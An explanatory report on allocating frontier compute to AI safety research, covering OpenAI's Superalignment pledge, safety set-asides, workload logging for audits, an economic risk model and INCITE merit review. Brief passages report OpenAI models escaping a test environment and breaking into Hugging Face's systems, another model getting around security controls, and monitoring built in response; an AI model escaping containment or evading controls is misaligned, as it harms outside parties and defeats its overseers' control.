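# Allocating scarce frontier compute to safety researchers by proposal and review

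## What frontier compute is and why safety researchers must ask for it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. Much of it runs on ordinary equipment, but some needs frontier compute, which is processor time on clusters large enough to train, modify or thoroughly test the most capable AI models. A few companies, governments and donors own or pay for those clusters, so researchers who want time on one must ask for it and explain how they would use it. Supercomputer centres and observatories have rationed time for decades through written proposals and expert review. Few AI companies have published how they divide compute among their safety teams.

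In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave worse because their training text contains so much about misbehaving AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied only the material about AI. For one model, roughly 1 percent of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well. On test questions that offered a good and a bad course of action, that model chose the bad one 9 percent of the time, against 45 percent for a model trained on unaltered text. A large gap remained after both models went through the same post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips.

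Suppose the team now wants to know whether the effect holds in a model as capable as the ones people use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to develop AI, estimates that xAI spent 246 million H100-hours and about $490 million on training Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI considers it significantly uncertain. By this estimate, training Grok 4 was about 12,000 times the size of one of the runs above, and no safety team can expect anyone to repeat such a run for a single experiment.

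The team could test the same question with less compute. Tice and colleagues found that changing the text in only the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. The team could therefore ask a company for a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, and for enough compute to redo the last tenth with altered text. The company's finished model would serve as the comparison. A tenth of Grok 4's total training compute is about 25 million H100-hours, or 100,000 chips for ten days. That is probably too high, since the total includes stages after base training, but it gives the order of magnitude. The request would have to go to the company that built the model, because nobody else has the checkpoint together with the text and code that produced it.

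The team can sometimes add its safety method at the end of training instead, which takes less compute. But in the experiments of *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models learned to reflect on whether their own output was safe, and further fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in those that had learned it only in post-training. Models that had also learned it in pretraining, the long first stage, kept it better. If this holds for large models, answering some safety questions requires a partly retrained large model. Testing whether it holds also requires experiments on large models.

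### Requests, awards and use

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip; Google's version is the TPU.) Supercomputer centres often count node-hours instead, where a node is a machine with several chips. The resource holder is the company, agency or donor that owns or pays for the compute and has the final say on its use. A request is the compute an applicant asks for, an award is what the resource holder grants, and use is what the project consumes.

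These amounts can differ considerably even when everyone is honest. The main experiments in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, took 450 to 600 GPU-hours, while the whole project, including exploratory and preliminary runs, took 800 to 1,000. A request that covered only the main experiments would have fallen about 40 percent short, so asking for more compute than the planned runs need does not prove that a researcher is padding the request.

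Oversubscription is total requests divided by the compute available. If a cluster can supply 1 million GPU-hours in a quarter and researchers ask for 3 million, oversubscription is 3.

### Having compute and having a model

People use "compute" loosely to cover several things that a safety project may need separately. Training compute is processor time for making or changing a model. Evaluation compute is processor time for running a model many times to test it. Model access is permission to work with a particular model, and ranges from credits for querying a company's service to a copy of the weights (the values of all the parameters) or checkpoints from earlier in training.

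*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) shows how much more compute training can take than evaluation. Pretraining each variant of its 1.7-billion-parameter model took six or seven days on 32 H100s, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning took about 16 GPU-hours, and the evaluations ran on one smaller chip. A grant of evaluation compute would not have covered the pretraining or fine-tuning.

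But evaluation also needs compute. Tice and colleagues asked each model 4,174 questions in eight formats, for over 33,000 answers per model. This takes little compute when a 6.9-billion-parameter model is choosing between two options. It takes more with a frontier model, and more still if the model must work on each test for hours.

The same project shows that model access is a poor substitute for either kind of compute. The team used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to write its test questions, and several other models to write nearly 15 million synthetic documents. The researchers could query Claude but could not retrain it. More H100-hours would not have helped, because Anthropic does not provide Claude's weights with its query credits. Conversely, a team that has a large model's weights but no cluster cannot run the model.

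Paying for model access does not guarantee it, either. In June 2026, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini, Google's flagship model, because demand exceeded capacity (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). Meta told its staff to economise. An outside safety group with a few thousand dollars of credits has less bargaining power than Meta.

### Four sources of supply

A safety researcher can look for frontier compute in four places. The first is a company's own cluster, which in practice is open only to the company's staff and people working with them. The second is access that a company grants to outsiders, which may be query credits or deeper access to the model. The third is public supercomputers, which governments pay for and scientists apply to use. The fourth is donors, who give either time on a cluster or credits to spend with a commercial provider.

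Only the company's own cluster has all the ingredients in one place. A public machine or a donor's cluster can supply training and evaluation compute, but companies keep the weights of their closed models, so researchers there work on models with public weights or train their own. When companies give outsiders access, it tends to be through credits, which let a researcher query the model but not change it. So only the company can grant the retraining request above, while several providers could support a study on the scale of Tice and colleagues'. Tice and colleagues work at the research organisation Geodesic Research, at Cambridge and Oxford, and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, none of which trains frontier models.

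### Why prices do not settle the matter

Researchers can buy the compute for small projects at market prices. The training runs in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) took about 120 GPU-hours on a single workstation chip, which anyone can rent for that long for a few hundred dollars. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, one run of the Tice study would cost between $55,000 and $71,000. An ordinary research grant could cover that, so no panel would need to allocate the compute.

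Larger blocks of compute are harder to buy, even for those who have the money. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a report by Wall Street Journal staff published in the Hindustan Times, described cloud providers that now require contracts of several years, with upfront payments often as high as 30 percent. One startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months, about 170,000 GPU-hours, and could not find a suitable contract. Y Combinator then set up a cluster for its startups. A research project, much like that startup's training run, needs many chips for a short time and then none.

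Managers at AI companies usually assign compute to teams, rather than have teams buy it from each other at a price. Google tried pricing it at Google Brain, an AI lab it merged with DeepMind in 2023. According to former employees quoted in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal system where the price moved with demand. Some pooled their credits, or spent those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still decided how many credits each person started with.

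A price would not help safety teams much anyway, because their findings earn little revenue. A safety result may spare the public some harm or give a company reason to delay a product, and no customer pays for either. Some safety work also improves a product and can compete on the usual terms, but the rest would be bidding against teams whose chips bring in money. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the reporters that "every TPU has three suitors" inside Google, though he was not reporting a measured oversubscription of 3. He thought a speculative project would struggle to compete with a paying customer. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found a startup, said that researchers who want more compute now often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Safety researchers probably feel the same pull, though none of the people quoted was describing a safety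 team.

### The shortage of 2026

Rents for AI chips rose steeply during 2026. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from Asianet Newsable, cites figures from the data firm Ornn for January to late October, when rents rose 160 percent for the H200, a successor to the H100, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the H100. The consultancy SemiAnalysis put the rise for an H100 on a one-year contract at 60 percent over twelve months. These measures cover different periods and types of contract, and agree only that rents rose. That is unusual for ageing hardware, which normally loses value each year.

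Some rental prices fell in November. An index price for Nvidia's B300 dropped from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. The drop came after a new US export rule left Asian data centres with chips they had meant to rent to Chinese customers, as The Business Times reported in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. SpaceX, which rents out large clusters, reportedly cut its price to smaller customers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. It is unclear whether prices will stay lower. The chief executive of Micron, one of three firms that make nearly all the memory these chips need, expects memory supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, as Engadget noted in *There is no end in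 sight for the GPU supply problem*.

Prices also do not seem to have fallen for the kind of compute that matters most here. Elon Musk said in late November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk sells this compute, so he has reason to talk up its price. If he is right, November's prices helped researchers running small studies but not those who want to retrain a frontier model.

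The shortage within the companies began before the price rise. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Key Context that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that its "most intense internal conversations" were about who gets it. Dai said that a large training run at Google in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. Those researchers had been promised compute that they could not use.

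The best-known case is Noam Shazeer's. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from the company he had founded, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini. Less than two years later, the Hindustan Times reported, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). The cut may not have been why he left, and his was not a safety team, but the case shows that seniority and a place on the company's most important product were not enough to protect an allocation. The Hindustan Times also reported that Google has a formal process for dividing compute, which its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides for projects he thinks important.

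### Two decisions

Two decisions determine how much compute a safety researcher receives. The first is how much goes to safety research in total, rather than to product work, paying customers and the training of new models. The second is how to divide that compute among safety projects. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to a safety team concerned only the first decision. According to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team never received that compute.

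Suppose a company has 100 million GPU-hours to spend in a quarter. Its executives give safety 2 million, but its safety teams ask for 6 million. A review panel can try to pick the best third of the requests, but however good its reviewers are, they will have to turn down two-thirds of the GPU-hours requested. The retraining experiment, at 25 million GPU-hours, would far exceed the entire safety allocation. If the executives double that allocation, oversubscription falls from 3 to 1.5, and many projects the panel would have refused can go ahead without any improvement in its judgment. A generous allocation can still be wasted, though, if it goes to whichever teams asked for the most.

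Proposals and review are mainly a method for making the second decision. The people who run the company, agency or foundation usually make the first, and they can do so without reading any proposals.

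## Reserving a share of a company's compute for safety

A safety set-aside is a share or amount of compute that its holder reserves for safety research before anyone judges individual requests. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. People still disagree about what it promised, mostly because the announcement left much unspecified.

### What a pledge has to pin down

A percentage of compute reserved for safety is hard to interpret unless the company says what total it is measured against. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes the compute that serves Anthropic's customers. If, for illustration, research and development used two-thirds of all the company's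 compute that week, safety work used about 4 percent of the whole. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share is not directly comparable with a share of compute, because budgets pay for salaries as well as chips.

The period over which a company measures its safety share matters because AI companies' fleets of chips grow so fast. A company that reserves a percentage of its current fleet has to find more chips for safety each time it expands. If it reserves a fixed number of chips, their share of the fleet shrinks every year. If it promises a total over several years, it can leave most of it to the end. Very short periods can also mislead, because a big training run that starts or finishes in the week of the count changes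 the safety share without any change in safety work.

The company also has to say which work counts as safety. Nearly everyone would count an experiment on whether a model hides its intentions. It is less clear whether to count the tests a company runs before every release, the filters that block dangerous requests, or training that makes a chatbot follow instructions better. If the definition is wide enough, a company can reach its percentage without giving its safety researchers any more compute.

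### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in less than a year, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and reassigned those who remained. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described how the team had got its compute, drawing on half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Between quarterly meetings, researchers could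 request "flex" compute, which meant GPUs beyond their budget for new projects. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

All of these sources were anonymous. Some feared for their jobs and some for their shares in the company, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from critics. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of the sources backed his account and said things got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its compute. Another source told Kahn that the shortage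 had been there from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI never planned for the compute it had pledged. If the others are right, fulfilling the pledge depended on Sutskever's influence. Neither account suggests that the public promise had much effect on decisions in the quarterly meetings.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development rather than theories about future ones.

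OpenAI gave its interpretation of the pledge in a letter to US senators later in 2024. It wrote that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said that it had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. Altman made the same claim in public.

The 2023 announcement partly supports him. In one passage, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. In another, it announced the team and the compute in a single sentence, as one effort, and most people understood it that way. The letter also loosened the promise, from compute for the control of superintelligent systems over four years to compute for AI safety in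 general over several years. Under the later wording, OpenAI could count routine safety testing of its products toward the promise. Even if the compute was never meant for one team, it is odd that managers kept turning down the team OpenAI had called its chief bet.

### How much 20 percent could have been

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

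Suppose OpenAI's machines can supply 100 units of compute in the first year, and the fleet triples every year. Tripling is a reasonable guess because Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that compute spending grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so the amount reserved for safety stays at 20 units however many chips it buys afterwards.

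| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 units spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 percent of the current fleet every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

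Under the readings that the promise's wording supports, safety would have received between 0.5 and 2 percent of OpenAI's four-year total compute. The last row shows how many people understood the promise, as 20 percent of all of OpenAI's compute, which the wording does not support.

This makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its word. In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, but the 20 percent pledge, spread evenly over four years, would have come to only 1.7 percent of the fleet in the second year. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle deliver most of the compute at the end. That would be of little use to a research team, which has to hire people and design experiments now and needs to know roughly how much compute it will have next quarter.

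### Who divides the compute inside OpenAI

In 2025, Brockman said that OpenAI's senior leaders split compute between research and products, and that the heads of research then divide the research share among projects. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, is one of those heads. According to the description of a podcast interview with him, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he helps decide which ideas get compute in a lab of 500 people and ranks about 300 internal projects.

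A ranking of that kind is a form of review, but the managers who do it are also responsible for the company's next model. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a weak source that summarizes reporting by The Information, says OpenAI's safety staff now report to Chen. If that is correct, the person who weighs safety projects against capability projects is responsible for both. This could help safety teams because he knows their work, or hurt them because he has a model to ship. With a set-aside, he would not have to make that comparison, because safety projects would compete only with each other.

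### The shifts of late 2026

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Chen had moved 5 to 10 percent of compute to safety. That would be a very large change if the percentage refers to OpenAI's entire fleet, and a smaller one if it refers to research compute. This was added to whatever compute safety teams already had, so it is not their total.

OpenAI was then under pressure to slow down. In July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It then resumed only some of the work, under stronger controls. In August, early tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and OpenAI moved it into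 more secure computing environments.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. By inference from these figures, Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the compute in the analysis, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI took this as evidence that compute stays useful when new controls arrive. It is less encouraging for safety researchers, because chips that a restriction frees go to the next team in the queue, and that will usually be another team building or running models unless somebody has reserved the chips for safety.

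On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, acknowledged that these would win back some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to safeguards and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier,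 Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following them voluntarily.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff may not use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Staff may use it for security and safety research once Anthropic has found it safe for internal use, Mynavi News reported. Safety researchers therefore have less competition for the company's best model during the waiting period, but they still need compute to run it.

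Altman and Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and asked for common standards, so that a company that takes longer over safety does not lose out to faster rivals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its pause in September, after another model got around its security controls, had put it at a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage is a reason to doubt that voluntary shifts will last.

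Nobody can convert most of these measures into GPU-hours. A six-week delay frees a lot of compute if the chips would otherwise have been training the new model, but Anthropic will probably use many of them to serve customers because demand is so high.

### Whether monitoring is safety research

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built a system to monitor its riskiest internal work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. A training job of 1 million GPU-hours would need about 200,000 more for monitoring.

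This 20 percent has almost nothing in common with the 20 percent of 2023, but monitoring could use up the compute reserved for safety. Suppose a company has 110 units of compute and spends 50 of them on work that it monitors at this rate. Monitoring then takes 10 units, or 9 percent of the total. If monitoring counts as safety research, the company can report a 9 percent safety share even if no safety researcher has run an experiment. That share would rise if the company did more dangerous work, because it would have more to monitor.

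A company should probably count the compute used to design a monitor and try to fool it toward the share reserved for safety research, and report the compute used to run the monitor separately, as part of what risky work requires. The reserve is meant to answer open questions, and running a known method on today's jobs doesn't do that. The case for counting both is that monitoring prevents harm directly, which a study of model behaviour may never do, and that the monitors' records are useful to researchers. A company that had to find the chips for monitoring elsewhere might also be tempted to monitor less.

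### Logging every workload

Drawing such lines across an entire company would require records that outsiders can check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to produce them. Their proposal is mainly meant to verify that a company has slowed its capability work (work that makes AI models more powerful), but a company would need much the same records to show that it had reserved the promised share of compute for safety.

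The company starts by logging every workload in a database, along with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also links to the code and data, and to any jobs or AI agents it started. For a model answering questions, the log includes the model, the amount of text, whether the output feeds back into training, and the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep it. For monitoring, the log lists the jobs being monitored.

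Next, the company converts all chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and uses both AI and people to classify the workloads. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also serves safety. In their invented example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research and development takes 64 percent of compute, serving customers takes 19 percent, and customer use that feeds back into training takes 2 percent. Filters against misuse take 4 percent, research without capability effects takes another 4 percent, and 7 percent sits idle. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent.

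The company then publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and estimated error rate. It adds short descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it classed as having no capability effects, drawn at random with probability proportional to their compute. An outside auditor checks all of this. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish where false statements have consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures.

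A sample of 30 projects is more likely to catch large cheats than small ones. If a tenth of the compute labelled "no capability effects" really went to capability work, the sample has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If a fiftieth did, the chance is about 45 percent. Even then, the auditor has to recognise the project from a description that the company wrote.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat. The company could run capability work on computers outside the logged fleet, or classify it as something else. They worry that both could happen without anyone lying, if staff under pressure to meet a target gradually stretch the definition of what counts. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives. With further safeguards, Dean and Larsen think the error could fall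 to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. That may be accurate enough to tell whether capabilities work takes 66 percent of compute or 20. But if the 6 percent is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that goes to research without capability effects in their example, so an auditor could not tell whether a small set-aside had doubled or disappeared.

Dean and Larsen's categories also fit a reserved share badly. Their category of research without capability effects could include work unrelated to safety. And because mixed work counts as capabilities, a method that makes a model both more honest and more useful would fall outside the safety share. They have good reason to be strict, since a loose rule would let capability work through. But the same rule would give a safety team a reason to avoid research that might also improve the product, including some of the most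 useful safety research.

### Whose compute should pay for it

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. He models one regulated company during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The period then lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control. Both figures are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also runs the model with a 25 percent chance.

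The risk of catastrophe at any moment has two parts. State risk builds up with time, because a dangerous model has more chances to cause harm the longer it is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slowly the company makes it. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

risk per month = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Safety research adds to S, with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the initial 5 percent share would happen without dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Capability research also has diminishing returns, so halving its share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, rather than the 18 one might expect.

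Taking compute from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each level, which adds state risk. This also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period is over.

In Gan's baseline, the best source of compute for safety depends on how many of those chips customers can use straight away. If they can use all of them, delay loses a lot of service, and taking compute from customers yields more safety per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research. If they can use none, delay loses little service, and capability research should give up compute as well. The break-even point comes when customers get 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends.

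In the main results, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the period. If shares stay constant, customers keep 35.2 percent of the compute and safety rises to 14.8 percent, almost three times its original share. By Gan's formula, this speeds up learning by about 36 percent. When the company uses more of the safety compute early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

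This doesn't mean that real companies should take the compute from their customers. Gan finds that once capability research's share of compute passes about 64 percent, it becomes the cheaper source, even if customers can use every freed chip. By his reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on compute goes to something other than paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but the share could easily be high enough to reverse the answer. The model also leaves out rivals' reactions, apart from a 12-month limit on delay, and assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the division of compute. Dean and Larsen's loopholes are a reason to doubt that assumption. The drop from 75 to 51 percent depends heavily on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, which nobody has measured.

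Two of his findings bear on pledges like OpenAI's. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later risk, so leaving most of the safety compute to the final year is a bad idea. A company also loses little by committing to constant shares before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capabilities. Applying the second finding again depends largely on being able to tell safety research from research that speeds up capabilities.

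### The case for a fixed share

The argument for a fixed share starts from the claim that some safety questions need frontier compute and the market pays little for the answers. The retraining experiment and the pull of short-term work at Google seem to be fairly good evidence for this.

Another argument for reserving a share is that managers who decide case by case will keep favouring work that pays sooner. The refused flex requests fit this well. But the Superalignment team did not get the compute it had been publicly pledged, so a pledge alone is not enough. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a pledge needs a stated total from which the share is calculated, a yearly schedule, and a definition of safety work that someone outside the company can check.

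The argument also depends on safety teams being able to use the extra compute well. A fifth of a 100,000-chip fleet is 20,000 chips, or 800 for each of the 25 people on the Superalignment team. That seems far too many for everyday experiments, though the retraining experiment would have used all 20,000 for more than seven weeks. A set-aside makes most sense when the company has large experiments waiting and enough people to run them. Anthropic's transfers of staff may help safety research as much as a transfer of chips would.

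Some people would rather not fix the share in advance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would have governments define danger thresholds for automated AI research and push a company to move resources out of the riskiest work only once it crosses one. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm. A conditional rule avoids tying up chips while the danger is low, but safety research takes time, and a team that gets its compute only after the company crosses the threshold starts late.

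The most serious objection to a fixed share is that a company can fill it with relabelled or poor work. A manager who must report that 10 percent of compute goes to safety, but whose safety teams use only 4 percent, will find it easiest to reclassify product testing. If that fails, the manager can approve weak experiments, because idle chips would look like a broken promise. Dean and Larsen's strict definition catches some of the relabelling but none of the weak experiments, since a badly designed study that teaches nobody anything also has no effect on capabilities and so meets the definition. An auditor with complete logs could tell how many GPU-hours the study used, but not whether it was worth running.

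A company could let reserved hours return to the general pool when no safety project is good enough. This would remove the pressure to waste them but give managers who want the chips a reason to reject every project. Carrying unused hours over to the next quarter for safety teams would be fairer, provided the company can supply them then. In either case, someone has to judge whether a project is good enough, ideally someone who gains nothing from the decision. A written proposal would also help with the relabelling. If researchers had to state before a run what it was meant to find out, an auditor could compare that statement with the logs.

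## How supercomputer centres turn proposals into awards

Most supercomputer centres choose projects by merit review, in which experts judge proposals against published criteria. The US Department of Energy uses merit review in INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), its programme for its largest machines. INCITE allocates up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. Another competition allocates 30 percent, and the directors of the two computing centres allocate the last 10 percent as they see fit. The department fixes these shares before anyone reads a proposal, much as a company would fix the share of compute it sets aside for safety research.

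### A proposal's path through INCITE

Suppose a team like Tice's wants to repeat its experiment on a series of larger models, all trained from scratch, and estimates that this would take 1 million node-hours on Frontier. Each node has four AI chips, so that is 4 million GPU-hours, or 200 of the original runs, ignoring that Frontier's chips are slower than H100s. INCITE supports the training of AI models. The latest awards listed by OLCF (2026), the centre that runs Frontier, include 1 million node-hours on Aurora for AI models of materials.

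The process starts with a call for proposals, a public notice that states what applicants can request, the deadline, and how reviewers will judge proposals. INCITE opened its call for 2027 on 8 April 2026 and closed it on 15 June. It expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* allows applicants 15 pages to explain the research and the planned runs. Applicants also attach a table of milestones with the node-hours for each.

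The eligibility check comes next. INCITE accepts applicants from any country and with any source of funding, but they must show that they need a machine of this size. It may consider requests below a fifth of the average award too small. It also does not review proposals without a milestone table, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026).

In the technical check, staff at the two centres assess whether the code runs efficiently and whether the node-hours requested match the planned work. The team has to show how the code's running time changes as it uses more nodes. If a job takes ten hours on 100 nodes, it should ideally take five on 200, using 1,000 node-hours either way. If it takes eight hours on 200 nodes, it uses 1,600 node-hours, and the team needs a good reason to run it that way. A request for one million node-hours might include eight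 training runs of 200 hours on 500 nodes, which use 800,000 node-hours, and leave 200,000 for exploratory runs and analysis. To measure its running times, the team can ask for a small startup award from the directors' 10 percent, preferably at least two months before the deadline.

Meanwhile, specialists score the science. They give the most weight to a project's potential impact, but also judge the method, the team and whether the request is reasonable. INCITE used 109 reviewers for its 2026 round, in panels organised by discipline, and can also send a proposal to a separate data and AI panel. Julia White, who managed INCITE at the time of the 2014 round, told Communications of the ACM that she normally wanted three reviewers for each proposal.

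The panels rate and rank the proposals, and an awards committee, made up of the centres' managers and INCITE's manager, selects the winners. The committee starts from the panels' rankings and uses the technical check to see whether the best projects are ready to run. According to Berrill and colleagues, reviewers judged 88 percent of proposals in the 2026 round meritorious, but INCITE accepted only 46 percent of the new ones. Most of the difficulty is therefore in ranking good proposals against each other, which reviewers can easily disagree about.

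The team hears the result in November and can start in February, seven and a half months after the deadline. It then reports on its milestones and publications every quarter. A team with a multi-year award must also apply for renewal each year, and reviewers check whether it met its milestones. INCITE renewed 19 of the 20 projects that applied in the 2026 round, so a project that wins a multi-year award will probably keep it.

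### Why INCITE may grant less than a team asked for

INCITE (2025) announced 75 awards for 2026 from 143 proposals, which requested more than 141 million node-hours in total. Two years earlier, it made the same number of awards from 108 proposals, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. In the 2026 round, oversubscription was about 2.2 on Frontier, 1.8 on Aurora and 2.8 on Polaris, a smaller machine that INCITE has since stopped offering.

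White described several reasons besides shortage for granting less than an applicant requested. Reviewers might find only part of a project compelling, or the centres' experts might think that better code could reach the same goals in fewer hours. The committee could also grant one year instead of three if the team had not made its case for the longer period.

The current committee tries to give each project enough time to achieve significant scientific goals, which is why Berrill and colleagues advise applicants to tie every run to a milestone. If the committee could spare only 600,000 node-hours for the team above, it could drop some of the models and let the team finish the rest. Cutting every training run short by 40 percent would be much worse, because the team might end up with no properly trained model.

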